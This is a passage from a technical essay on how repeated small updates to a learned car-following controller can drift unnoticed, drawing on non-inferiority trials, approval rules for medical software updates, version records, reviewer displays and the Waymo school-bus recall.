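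Faster computers won't remove the difficulty entirely. Deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Verifying a single network is also hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the aircraft networks among its benchmarks, with a time limit of 116 seconds for each property. The original checks of these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

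For a controller that chooses among separate actions, an engineer might want to prove that both versions always choose the same one. That is usually impossible over a large region, because removing units or retraining changes some decisions. Teuber and colleagues propose a weaker property, requiring the same choice only where the old network is confident. On networks that classify particle collisions, with 20 to 80 units per layer, they attempted 1,600 proofs with a limit of ten minutes each. Their tool, VeryDiff, completed 77 proofs, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose tool, and found counterexamples in 1,427 others. In one case, it proved in five minutes that two small networks agreed wherever the old one was at least 90% confident.

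The advantage of differential verification shrinks as the two networks' parameters diverge, so proofs about neighboring versions may be fast even when a proof about versions 0 and 50 is too slow. By the triangle inequality, the weekly proofs still limit the total change. If each of the fifty proofs shows that the commands differ by at most 0.03 m/s² for every state in the same region, the commands of versions 0 and 50 differ by at most 1.5 m/s² in that region.

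According to Teuber and colleagues, the available tools for proving equivalence did not rigorously guard against rounding errors, so a "proved" result could in principle be wrong in a borderline case.

### What is left for simulation

A proof of ε-equivalence covers the networks' outputs but not their effect on the car's motion. In the running example, a constant difference of 0.03 m/s² between the outputs shifts the following gap by 0.6 meters, because the rule adjusts acceleration by 0.05 m/s² for each meter of error in the gap. In an unstable loop, the same difference could cause a shift that keeps growing.

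*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a common way to prove safety in a closed loop. A tool starts with a set of possible states and calculates every state the controller and the plant could reach after one step, then repeats this for each later step. Since the exact set is usually too complicated to compute, the tool uses a larger set that contains it. If the larger set never includes a collision, the controller is safe for that starting set and number of steps, assuming the model of the plant is correct.

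Simulation has to test whatever lies outside the region or model that the proof covers. For the vehicle-following controller, this includes other drivers' reactions, sensor failures, slippery roads, limits on braking force, and any camera or radar network too large to verify. It also has to show whether a smaller margin leads to worse outcomes on the road.

An engineer can estimate a margin for a neural controller by making the simulation harder until the controller fails. For example, she can add a delay to its commands and lengthen the delay until the swings in following distance stop dying out. For the simple linear rule, this test would give 1.9 seconds for version 0 and 1.0 second for version 50. A nonlinear controller might recover from a small disturbance but not from a large one, so she should repeat the test with disturbances of different sizes, and with heavier cars and worn tires.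 The result is only an estimate from the cases she tried, but it can reveal a loss of margin long before the car fails an ordinary test.

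## Which approval rules let drift through?

An approval rule specifies which older version a new one must match, how much worse the new one may perform, and how strong the evidence must be. Drug regulators have faced these choices for more than twenty years, and their experience shows how a series of sound approvals can still lead to a bad product.

### How a drug passes a non-inferiority trial

A new drug may cost less or have fewer side effects than the standard one without curing more patients. Its maker can then run a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether the new drug is at most slightly worse than the standard. The *non-inferiority margin*, Δ, is the largest acceptable loss of effectiveness. Patients receive one drug or the other at random, and statisticians calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference in results. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline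 on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the new drug passes if the whole interval lies above −Δ. A drug worse by exactly the margin then has a 2.5% chance of passing.

The same test works for controllers. Suppose a new version's scenario pass rate is 1 percentage point lower than the old one's, with a confidence interval for the difference from −2.5 to +0.5 points. The new version passes the test if the margin is 3 points but fails if it is 2.

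Choosing the margin requires knowing how much the standard drug helps. In *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, Fleming (2008) uses the example of bivalirudin, which caused fewer major bleeds than the standard drug in procedures to open blocked heart arteries. In earlier trials, patients who went without the standard drug had 1.82 times the odds of death, a heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure, with a confidence interval from 1.40 to 2.32. Fleming takes the cautious end of that interval, 1.40, and requires the new drug to keep at least half of the benefit, which gives a margin of about 1.19. In the bivalirudin trial, the odds on bivalirudin were 1.09 times those on the standard drug, but the confidence interval reached 1.32, so the trial did not rule out a loss larger than the margin.

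A weaker rule would approve any product unless the test proves that it is worse by more than the margin. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares the two rules on a software update that lowers a score by 0.20, with a margin of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. The weaker rule approves this update 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule approves it less than 0.1% of the time. The weaker rule also rewards a manufacturer for testing less, because a noisy measurement seldom proves harm.

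Anything that makes two products look more alike makes the new one easier to approve, even under the stricter rule. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. The equivalent for a car would be test drives in which a fixed safety guard overrides both versions. Drives without hard braking have the same effect, because a car that follows at 1.0 second completes them as safely as one that follows at 2.0 seconds.

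### Bio-creep

The margin limits the loss only in a single comparison, so losses can accumulate over several. Suppose drug B passes against drug A, C against B, and D against C. If each drug keeps only half the benefit of the one before, D keeps one eighth of A's benefit, even though every trial applied the same reasonable standard. This is called *bio-creep*. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, trace the concern back to at least 2003. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns that bio-creep could affect coronary stents and heart valves if manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one.

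Gladstone and Vach also examined the margins in 174 trials and simulated how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the standard. In their middle scenario, in which 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse, the median chance was 56%. The result depends heavily on that assumed 69%, but it suggests that ordinary margins screen out only some of the inferior treatments. Many of the losses would be small, but small losses add up over a chain of trials.

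Medical researchers have proposed two remedies. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the trials that originally compared the reference drug with a placebo, which is an anchored comparison. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* is for finding the shortest effective course of treatment. The cure rate can erode if researchers replace the standard course each time a shorter one passes, so the design tests all the durations in one trial. An engineer does something similar by running every stored version of the controller on the same scenarios.

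### Five ways to approve a software update

A developer can propose software updates far more often than a drug company can propose new drugs. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied automatic rules for deciding whether to approve each update. In their simulations, the software classifies patients as sick or healthy. Its *sensitivity* is the share of sick patients it classifies as sick, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy.

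They call an update *acceptable* to an older version if it is better on at least one measure and no more than ε worse on any. They compared these rules, along with one that never approves an update (Fixed):

- *Blind* approves every update.
- *Reset* tests each update against the last approved version, with a 5% error rate.
- *Baseline* tests each update against the first version, also with a 5% error rate.
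- *aACP-BAC* requires an update to be acceptable to every previously approved version, and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- *aACP-BABR* makes the same comparisons but allows more errors to developers who have proved real improvements.

Reset uses an adjacent comparison, and Baseline uses an anchored one. The long names refer to automatic algorithmic change protocols that control either the "bad approval count" or the "bad approval and benchmark ratios".

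Error control is necessary because wrong approvals accumulate over many tests, just as false alarms do. If a developer proposes 50 bad updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%.

Under aACP-BAC, an approval is bad if the update is unacceptable relative to any previously approved version. The rule keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window at or below a limit, which was 0.2 in a window of 15 time points in the simulations. Each proposal uses part of this error budget until it leaves the window. If the developer proposes one update at every time point and spreads the budget evenly, each update is allowed an error rate of about 1.3%.

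The tests start with the oldest approved version and stop at the first failure. A bad update can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so each test can use the full 1.3%, however many older versions there are. A failed update can be retested as new patient data arrive, up to a maximum waiting time.

With this window, the budget allows between two and three bad approvals on average over 200 time points. But with an infinite window, used budget would never return, and eventually even good updates would have almost no chance of passing.

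### Two simulations with opposite results

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a developer whose updates were designed to provoke bio-creep. Each proposed update was 0.025 worse on one of two measures and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between updates. They set ε to 0.05 and ran the simulation 50 times, for 200 time points each.

Every such update is acceptable to the version before it. After two approvals, however, the software is 0.0125 worse than the original on both measures. After eight approvals, each measure has fallen four times and risen four times:

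$$4\times(-0.025)+4\times 0.0125=-0.05$$

After eight approvals, each measure has therefore fallen by the whole margin, and Reset does not prevent a ninth. In the simulation, Reset let both measures fall from about 0.79 to 0.72. The two error-controlled rules and Baseline prevented the drift. They usually stopped approving updates after about one, because the second would have left the software worse than the original on both measures.

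In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 time points and then alternated between declining and improving every ten. This time Baseline did worst of the rules that test updates. The early improvements had made the software much better than the first version, so a declining version could lose most of those gains and still beat the first one. Baseline approved about 42 updates on average, while Reset approved fewer than three. The table, from the study's 2019 preprint, shows sensitivity in both simulations. Specificity was nearly the same.

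| Rule | Deterioration: at the end | Rise and fall: at the end | Rise and fall: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Blind | not shown | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Reset | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| aACP-BAC | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| aACP-BABR | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Reset did well in the second simulation because the declining versions were worse on both measures, and the rule requires an improvement on at least one. It let drift through in the first simulation because every loss came with a gain. In the running example, too, each update takes away a little braking room but reduces driver overrides. A non-inferiority rule that requires no improvement would be weaker than Reset and could let through a slow decline on every measure at once.

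Comparing an update with every approved version avoids both problems, because the update must come within the margin of the best value approved so far on each measure. Suppose version 0 passes 90% of hard-braking scenarios, version 20 passes 98%, and the margin is 2 points. Baseline would accept a later version that passes 91%. Reset might also accept it after a series of small losses, each accompanied by a gain on another measure. The error-controlled rules would require about 96%.

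### The price of caution

Strict rules delay good updates. In one simulation, a developer retrained the software on a growing set of patient data, so it improved quickly at first and then leveled off. All the rules that allowed updates ended with nearly the same quality, because the developer eventually proposed an improvement large enough to prove under the strict rules. Averaged over time, however, sensitivity was 0.92 under Blind, 0.84 under Reset and about 0.83 under the error-controlled rules.

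Catching up is harder when each improvement builds on the last approved version. Feng, Emerson and Simon tested this with a developer whose proposals were each 4 percentage points better on both measures than the version in service. They report that the final models under aACP-BABR and Reset differed by 4% on average, which is the size of one update. The difference is smaller in the preprint's table, where both rules end at 0.80 and their averages over time are 0.76 and 0.77.

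The harm from delaying a car's update depends on what the update does. If it fixes weak emergency braking, cars keep driving with the fault for each extra week of testing.

### When may the reference version change?

Baseline's poor result supports *re-baselining*, which means replacing the reference version with a later one. A first version that has long been surpassed is too easy to match, and it may not run on new hardware. But each replacement can erase the record of earlier drift, so the rule for replacing the reference matters as much as the tolerance.

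In aACP-BABR, the reference moves only to a new *benchmark*, an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark with no margin for losses. Apart from statistical errors, performance therefore can't fall a little with each new benchmark. Each one also enlarges the developer's error budget, and two within a window raise it from 0.2 to 0.6. If every approval enlarged the budget, a developer could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable when compared with the other, so Feng, Emerson and Simon tied the reward to benchmarks instead.

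Benchmarks protect only the measures that define superiority. If the manufacturer measures only driver overrides, successive versions with slightly shorter following gaps may each prove superior and become the new benchmark, moving the reference gap from 2.0 seconds to 1.0. The manufacturer could prevent this by adding braking room to the required measures, so that a version with less room can't become a benchmark.

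A calendar rule moves the reference at fixed intervals, whatever has happened in between. Suppose the manufacturer allows a change of up to 0.30 seconds from the reference but adopts the current version as the new reference every 13 weeks. If the gap shrinks by 0.02 seconds a week, the references in weeks 13, 26 and 39 are 1.74, 1.48 and 1.22 seconds. No version is ever more than 0.26 seconds from its reference, so the alarm never goes off while the gap halves. The limit caps the speed of change, at 0.30 seconds a quarter or 1.2 seconds a year, but not the total change.

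Under a review rule, the reference moves only after a team examines the whole change and accepts it. The table compares the rules under the same steady drift and the same 0.30-second limit. In the review row, the team reviews the controller whenever the alarm goes off and accepts the change every time.

| When the reference moves | Alarms by week 50 | Distance from the reference in week 50 |
|---|---|---|
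| After every approval | none | 0.02 seconds |
| Every 13 weeks | none | 0.22 seconds |
| After a full review | weeks 16, 32 and 48 | 0.04 seconds |
| Never | every week from week 16 | 1.00 second, if updates continue |

The car follows at 1.0 second in every row, and only the last row shows how far it has moved. Reviews are a large improvement on the calendar rule because people make three deliberate decisions. But if each review covers only the latest change of 0.32 seconds, people can accept a small loss each time and let the losses add up. The team should therefore also see the total change from version 0, which is 0.32 seconds at the first review, 0.64 at the second and 0.96 at the third. That requires keeping version 0, or at least its measured distance from each later reference, after another version replaces it as the reference.

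For medical software, Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest using an automatic rule to approve routine updates and having human experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, because their own rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. A manufacturer that releases weekly would make about a hundred updates in two years, so it would also need an alarm that can bring the review forward.

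Another option is to keep the original reference and require more improvement after each approval. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, require each update to beat the first version by a set amount, and they add 0.01 to that amount after every approval. Later updates therefore can't undo proven gains. This works only for something the manufacturer wants to keep improving. It makes no sense for a following gap, because neither a longer nor a shorter gap is always better.

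### Controlling errors over an unlimited series

That 2022 study mainly examines what happens when a developer tests every update on the same data, the kind of overuse that makes a frozen suite unreliable. It is part of a joint project with the University of California, San Francisco, described in the FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*. The researchers simulated a developer who starts with the best possible model and proposes 50 changes, all of them harmful, using earlier results on 100 test cases to guide the search. An ordinary test at a 10% error rate approved at least one inferior change in 75% of runs. Its results also indicated that accuracy had improved by at least 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

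Correcting for every possible sequence of test results reduced the error rate to 10% but blocked many good updates. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and up to 15 updates, this correction approved only two updates on average, while the best new procedure approved 5.5. When that procedure approves an update, it passes the update's share of the error budget on to later tests. The developer must also write an update plan in advance, and updates that stay closer to the plan need a smaller correction.

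New test data for each update remove the overfitting, but the risk of a wrong approval still grows with the number of updates. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, control it with a shrinking budget. They study AI agents that analyze data, for example to decide whether two drug products are equivalent. Before each update goes into service, they run it on newly simulated data for which the correct decision is "no", and they require its rate of wrong "yes" decisions to stay below a fixed limit. Update number $r$ gets a share of the error budget proportional to $1/r^2$:

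$$\delta_r=\frac{6}{\pi^2r^2}\,(\delta-\delta_0)$$

Here $\delta$ is the total risk of ever approving a version that breaks the limit, and $\delta_0$ is a small part of it that covers uncertainty about the reference method. The shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the series lasts. With $\delta$ = 0.5%, the guaranteed number of simulations for the fiftieth update is only about twice that for the first, because it grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta_r$.

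Sun and colleagues tested the method in two examples, with 20 runs of ten updates each. Without validation, the rate of wrong decisions reached 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in the other, against a target of 5%. With validation it stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the detection power that an ideal choice of updates would have given them. Because the limit is fixed, tolerated losses can't accumulate. As with Baseline, though, an update that stays within the limit can still lose earlier gains in power.

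A budget for errors does not by itself limit drift. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, certifies updates by comparing each new model with the one it replaces. If both models give the same answer to a question, the update can't have changed the score on it, so people need to check only the answers that differ. If the models differ on less than the tolerated share of questions, people don't need to check any answers. In tests on 785 pairs of models, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any human labels.

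Balachandran also spreads one error budget over an endless series of updates and argues that this rules out bio-creep, in the sense that a false verdict anywhere in the series is unlikely. But a "safe" verdict means only that the loss is smaller than the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and each approved model becomes the baseline for the next comparison. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, fifty "safe" verdicts could all be true while the score falls by almost 50 points.

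As with the frozen suite, limiting drift takes less work with an anchored comparison than with comparisons between successive versions. If a similar share of answers changes every week, Balachandran's formula implies that one audit against version 0 with a tolerance of 2 points needs no more labels than a single weekly audit with a tolerance of 0.04 points. The manufacturer would need fifty of those weekly audits to guarantee the same 2-point limit.

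All these methods fix the strictness of the rule in advance. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, points out that the best strictness depends on how stable the data are and how good the proposed updates tend to be. Feng's method considers a range of rules, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have worked well on recent data. In simulations it learned to approve good updates quickly in stable conditions and to hold back when drops in performance were common. The drawback for a controller is that serious failures are rare, so a long run without collisions could teach the system to approve updates more readily, even as the following gap shrinks.

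### When the controller changes its own test data

Feng, Emerson and Simon limit their study to software whose predictions don't affect the outcomes used to judge it. A program that counts cells in a blood sample doesn't change the sample, so a developer can run ten versions on it and compare their results with the same correct count. A car's controller affects what happens next, so a developer can't use road records from version 20 to determine how many near-misses version 21 would have had.

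The rules also assume that better versions stay better. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing, aACP-BAC approved updates that looked good only at that moment. The software ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for software that had never changed. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore recommend checking that rankings are stable before using either error-controlled rule. Balachandran found a related problem when the data changed during an audit. Intervals that should miss the true value at most 5% of the time missed it 6.4% of the time under smooth change and 15.9% under sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation on recent data lowered the miss rate under bursts to 6.5%.

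Weather and traffic can cause such changes for any system, but a controller can also cause them itself. Fleming gives a medical parallel in which some bacteria became resistant to the antibiotic vancomycin after years of use. In a trial among patients with resistant infections, a useless new drug would match vancomycin and could pass as non-inferior. Similarly, if other drivers learn that the manufacturer's cars leave no room to cut in and stop trying, a road trial might find no difference between a version that handles cut-ins well and one that handles them badly.

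Balachandran's shortcut also fails for controllers when it is applied to individual actions. Two versions can choose the same action in 99.9% of recorded states and still have collision rates that differ by more than 0.1 percentage points, because one different action can change the rest of a drive. The shortcut does work if it counts whole simulated drives in which the two versions never differ, but a retrained controller with continuous commands would have almost no such drives.

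The most practical solution is to apply the approval rules to closed-loop simulations, with each scenario as one observation. Newly drawn scenarios can take the place of the simulated data that Sun and colleagues use. The error guarantees then hold for the simulated traffic, and for real roads only to the extent that simulated drivers behave like real ones. If the fleet has changed how other people drive, the engineer has to update the simulated drivers and rerun the older approved versions, since their ranking may have changed.

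Even then, a rule can detect drift only in the quantities it tests, so the manufacturer also needs a test for the following gap. When neither a higher nor a lower value is better, the European Medicines Agency's draft describes an *equivalence test*, in which the whole confidence interval has to lie between −Δ and +Δ. The manufacturer could apply this test to the time gap, always comparing the new version with version 0 and using a margin of 0.30 seconds. Updates could still improve everything else, but any version that followed at less than 1.7 or more than 2.3 seconds would almost certainly fail.

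## How can accumulated change be shown to the people who must judge it?

An approval rule can stop an update automatically, but people set its limits, grant exceptions and decide whether to accept a change that exceeds them. To make these decisions, they need to see how much the controller has changed since the last full review, which the weekly approval forms don't show.

### What a version record contains

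*RoboLineage* (2026), an open-source system for developers of robot policies, already keeps much of the necessary record. For each version, it stores the parent, the training code and a locked list of training recordings, with hashes. Its test summaries include any loss of performance against earlier versions. It links the release decision (deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data) to the evidence behind it, and records any human decision to overrule the software.

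The list of training data has to preserve the order in which the controller learned from it. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) studies how to remove one user's corrections from a robot policy that learns as people use it. Retraining in a single pass without that user's data produced the wrong policy because it lost the original training order, but replaying the training in order produced the right one.

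A record should also explain why each update happened. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that developers keep revising while their system is in use. The document sets dates for regular reviews, names events that trigger an earlier one, and includes a changelog with the reason for each update. Developers often describe a trained model in a short summary called a model card. The researchers argue that a series of these cards is not enough, because the cards leave out why the developers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would prove them wrong.

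To show drift, the manufacturer has to add a running total. Suppose it allows a change of 0.30 seconds from version 0 and runs 1,000 frozen scenarios on every version. Its record for version 14 might look like this:

| Entry | Version 14 |
|---|---|
| Replaces | Version 13 |
| Reference | Version 0, approved at 2.00 seconds |
| File hashes | Controller, training code, data list, simulator |
| Training data | Fleet drives from weeks 1 to 13, in stored order |
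| Reason for the update | Fewer driver overrides |
| Expected to stay the same | Results in hard braking |
| Following gap | 1.72 seconds |
| Change from version 13 | −0.02 ± 0.01 seconds |
| Change from version 0 | −0.28 ± 0.01 seconds |
| Allowance left | 0.01 of 0.30 seconds |
| Exceptions | Snow scenarios postponed to week 15 after a simulator fault |
| Decision | Hold for a full review |
| Decided by | Head of the safety team (name and date) |

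The remaining allowance is 0.01 seconds rather than 0.02 because the true change could be as large as 0.29 seconds. A regulator can read the approved gap, the current gap and the remaining allowance without knowing statistics. An engineer can use the hashes to find the exact files and repeat the tests.

The rule on following gaps would have let version 14 through. The team put it on hold because of the results by hazard, which compare it with version 0 on 250 scenarios of each kind:

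| Hazard | Lost | Gained | Runs in which the hazard occurred, version 0 / version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking ahead | 9 | 1 | 250 / 250 |
| Cut-in | 2 | 10 | 240 / 221 |
| Stopped truck | 3 | 1 | 250 / 250 |
| Sensor failure in a curve | 2 | 3 | 250 / 250 |

Overall, version 14 lost 16 scenarios and gained 15, so its pass rate fell by only 0.1 percentage points. But it lost nine hard-braking scenarios and gained one, which would happen by chance only 1.1% of the time. This contradicts the expectation in the record. The improvement on cut-ins is also doubtful, because in 19 more runs than before, the car left too little room for anyone to cut in.

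An engineer may also want to know which inputs a new version relies on more than the old one did. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat, 2025) measures this by comparing how much each input contributes to the two versions' outputs. The method might show that a controller now depends more on the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, but Hemmat tested it only on 45 pairs of simple classifiers.

### A line and a grid

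The simplest display is a line chart of how much the following gap has changed since version 0, with the limit drawn in advance. Under steady drift, the line crosses the 0.30-second limit in week 16. But this line would stay flat if only emergency braking got weaker, so the chart needs a separate line for each hazard. Every line also needs to keep version 0 as its reference, because a line that resets to zero whenever the reference version changes may never reach the limit.

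Weekly changes that cancel each other are hard to see on this chart, especially if it has one point per month. A grid showing the distance between every pair of the 51 versions makes them visible, with darker squares for larger distances. Steady drift makes squares darker the farther they are from the diagonal, while a single jump leaves two pale blocks along the diagonal.

The color scale can hide all of this, because many plotting programs make the largest distance the darkest color by default. Under steady drift, the grid for week 10 would have the same shading as the grid for week 50, even though the largest distance has grown from 0.20 to 1.00 second. The manufacturer should choose one scale before the first update and use it for every grid. The grid also doesn't show whether the gap grew or shrank, or in which situations the versions differ.

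*Behavior Graphs* (2026) offers a way to examine the situations themselves when there are too many recordings to watch. Software groups similar stretches of a robot's behavior and calculates how often each group leads to another, or to success or failure. Comparing the graphs of two versions might show that following a car leads to hard braking more often in the newer one.

### Replays of the largest differences

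A side-by-side replay is the easiest display to understand, but it needs to include the reference version. In the earlier hard-braking scenario, version 0 stops with 26 meters to spare, and version 50 hits the vehicle ahead. A replay of versions 49 and 50 would not show this change because both collide and their starting gaps differ by only 58 centimeters.

In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) developed an early method for automatically choosing which moments to replay. One program controls a game while the software checks what a second program would do in each state. When they disagree, the second program takes over for a few steps, and the software compares the state it reaches with the one the first program reaches. The software ranks the disagreements by the difference in value between the two final states, using both programs' estimates, and shows the top five. It then swaps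 the programs' roles and repeats the process.

Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 people, who watched pairs of programs play the game Frogger and chose the better player. Some saw these disagreement clips, while others saw separate highlights of each program's most important moments. The viewers of the disagreement clips chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs. In the highlights, a clip of the best player jumping between logs apparently made it look indecisive, so some viewers preferred a weaker player.

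In a second study, 45 people watched simulated cars on a highway and judged which car gave more weight to, for example, speed or distance. The disagreement clips were significantly better than highlights for one of the two pairs of cars, mostly because the highlights of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Participants in the two studies were no more confident or satisfied with disagreement clips than with highlights.

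Some disagreements reflect a difference in skill, and others a difference in goals. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) presents a method for separating the two. Weaker emergency braking in a car would be a loss of skill, which a reviewer would want repaired. A shorter following gap may reflect a different balance between safety and convenience, in which case the reviewer would want a decision about priorities.

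Amitai and Amir's method doesn't work for continuous commands, because two versions would disagree in almost every state. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, solved this by searching for whole scenes in which two robots behave as differently as possible. The search controlled a simulated crowd of ten people while each robot tried to cross it. It scored each scene by how much the robots' commands differed and by how far apart the robots ended up, since differences in commands at every step can still cancel out.

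The three robots in their study were snapshots from a single training run, much like versions of one controller. Forty people watched the clips and identified the better robot of a pair 95% of the time, compared with 54% for randomly chosen clips. When ranking all three, 65% got the order right, compared with 30% for random clips. Random clips were least helpful for telling the best two robots apart, because good robots behave alike in most scenes. This problem would probably be worse for weekly releases, which are likely to differ much less than these snapshots.

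The study closest to an approval decision is by Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*. They recruited 308 people and analyzed the results of 280. In each of five rounds, participants corrected a program that collected balls on a grid, and the software then proposed an updated policy. One group saw both policies on the board where they had made the corrections, and another saw them on the board where their scores differed most. (Two more groups saw a random board or no comparison.)

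When an update made the program worse overall, 73% of judgments were correct in the group that saw the largest difference, but only 42% in the group that saw the familiar board. People tend to assume that an update has helped, and a replay of the situation they had just corrected did little to change that assumption. The group that saw the familiar board was better at recognizing improvements on that board, with 90% of judgments correct compared with 78%. An engineer who demonstrates a fix only in the scenario that prompted it may therefore lead reviewers to overrate the whole update.

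Showing only the differences can also make a policy harder to understand. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict a program's next move in a maze. Participants had either a complete description of its policy or a description of how it differed from a policy they had memorized. They generally did better with the complete description when it was no longer than the description of differences, and no worse when it was longer. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with such tasks. A regulator should probably get a full description of version 50 and a list of its differences from version 0.

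Viewers' opinions are a poor guide to whether a display works. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people four kinds of explanation of a program playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked which of four goals the program was pursuing. People answered correctly 53% of the time when shown videos of similar moments from training, but only 22.5% of the time when shown which parts of the screen most affected the next move, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation were unrelated to how often they were right. A manufacturer should therefore test its displays with updates it knows are harmful and count how many the reviewers catch.

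These studies recruited members of the public online, not safety engineers or regulators, and none tested whether people notice drift over dozens of small updates. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, participants always compared an update with the policy it would replace.

### How a display can mislead

A single score can hide changes that cancel out, as version 14's 0.1-point fall did. In the *LIBERO-MAX* robot-arm tests, moving the camera during a task left one policy's success rate almost unchanged, although 66 tasks went from success to failure and 67 from failure to success. A score can also leave out how the robot behaved. *RoboEval* (2025) compares two policies that succeeded in 4% and 6% of attempts to stack two blocks, but the robot hit itself far more often under one of them. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators sometimes clearly preferred one of two policies with equal scores,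 for example because it succeeded on the first try.

Choosing a limit or a measure after seeing the results can make almost any change look acceptable. If the manufacturer had first set the limit in week 20, when the gap had shrunk by 0.40 seconds, 0.50 seconds might have seemed reasonable.

*CriticHack* (2026) tested whether a robot arm picked up the wrong object more often when trained with one reward than with another. Before the first trial, the researchers chose the statistic and required its whole 95% confidence interval to lie above zero. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% with one reward and 10.0% with the other. Because the researchers had named this failure in advance, readers had less reason to suspect them of searching through many kinds of failure for the worst one.

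The manufacturer could easily select replays dishonestly, for example by showing version 50 in smooth traffic, where it looks at least as good as version 0. An automatic method prevents this, but ranking situations by the programs' own value estimates can also distort the selection. If both versions learned to reduce driver overrides but not to preserve braking room, their estimates might rank the shorter gap as unimportant. A fixed safety measure, such as the distance left after stopping, would be a better basis for ranking. Each clip should also be labeled with how often the situation occurs, since five dramatic differences could come from one drive in 10,000.

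Too many alarms can lead reviewers to ignore the important ones. If the manufacturer tests each of the 72 combinations of hazard and driving conditions separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will average 3.6 false alarms a week even if nothing has changed. It could use a stricter threshold for single combinations and keep the usual one for whole hazard classes. When *RoboLineage* sorted 500 robot recordings, it sent 74 to a person, who changed the software's decision in 18 cases. About one useful warning in four is workable for 74 recordings, but the *RoboLineage* developers warn that the queue could become a bottleneck as the workload grows.

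### Letting outsiders check the results

Outsiders sometimes notice a change in behavior before they get any data about it. When Waymo's cars became more assertive in 2025, SFist reported that William Riggs, an engineering professor, was documenting the changes by riding in the cars. One change was a rolling start at a crosswalk before a pedestrian had completely left the road.

Outside evidence can also contradict a developer's assurance. In late 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. Waymo told the school district, Austin ISD, on November 5 that software updates had dealt with the problem. The district replied that it had recorded five more violations since then, one of them while a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may not have had the final software, since Waymo told ABC7 that its whole fleet had an update by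 November 17.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall in December to update the software and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. But the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists further incidents on January 12 and 14. Education Week (2026) put the total at 23. In ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas*, technology analyst Ahmed Banafa asked whether the company would let a third party check the fix.

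The cameras showed that the problem continued, but a count of violations can't show whether the update made them rarer without the number of stopped buses the cars encountered before and after it. An independent reviewer with Waymo's raw results could have compared the old and new software on the same bus scenarios. Raw results also let a reviewer recalculate distances, split averages by hazard and choose different replays. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues more broadly for "design receipts", records that would let affected communities link a system's effects to its developers' choices.

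Manufacturers can object to the cost of this, though storage is a minor part of it. Recordings in *RoboLineage*'s tests averaged 73 megabytes, and the structured record added less than 0.1%. At that size, 1,000 scenarios for each of 51 versions would fit on one 4-terabyte drive. People's time costs more, and *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, lists it as a limitation of every method that relies on human verdicts. Watching 1,000 half-minute runs takes more than eight hours, so a reviewer would have to let software check most of them and watch only a small selection.

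Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Road recordings can reveal where people drive, details of failures could help competitors or attackers, and developers could train on sealed scenarios once they became public. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but one reviewer could still have access under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer could start with simulated results, which contain no customer's journeys, and run stored versions of the controller on new scenarios without seeing the controller's parameters.

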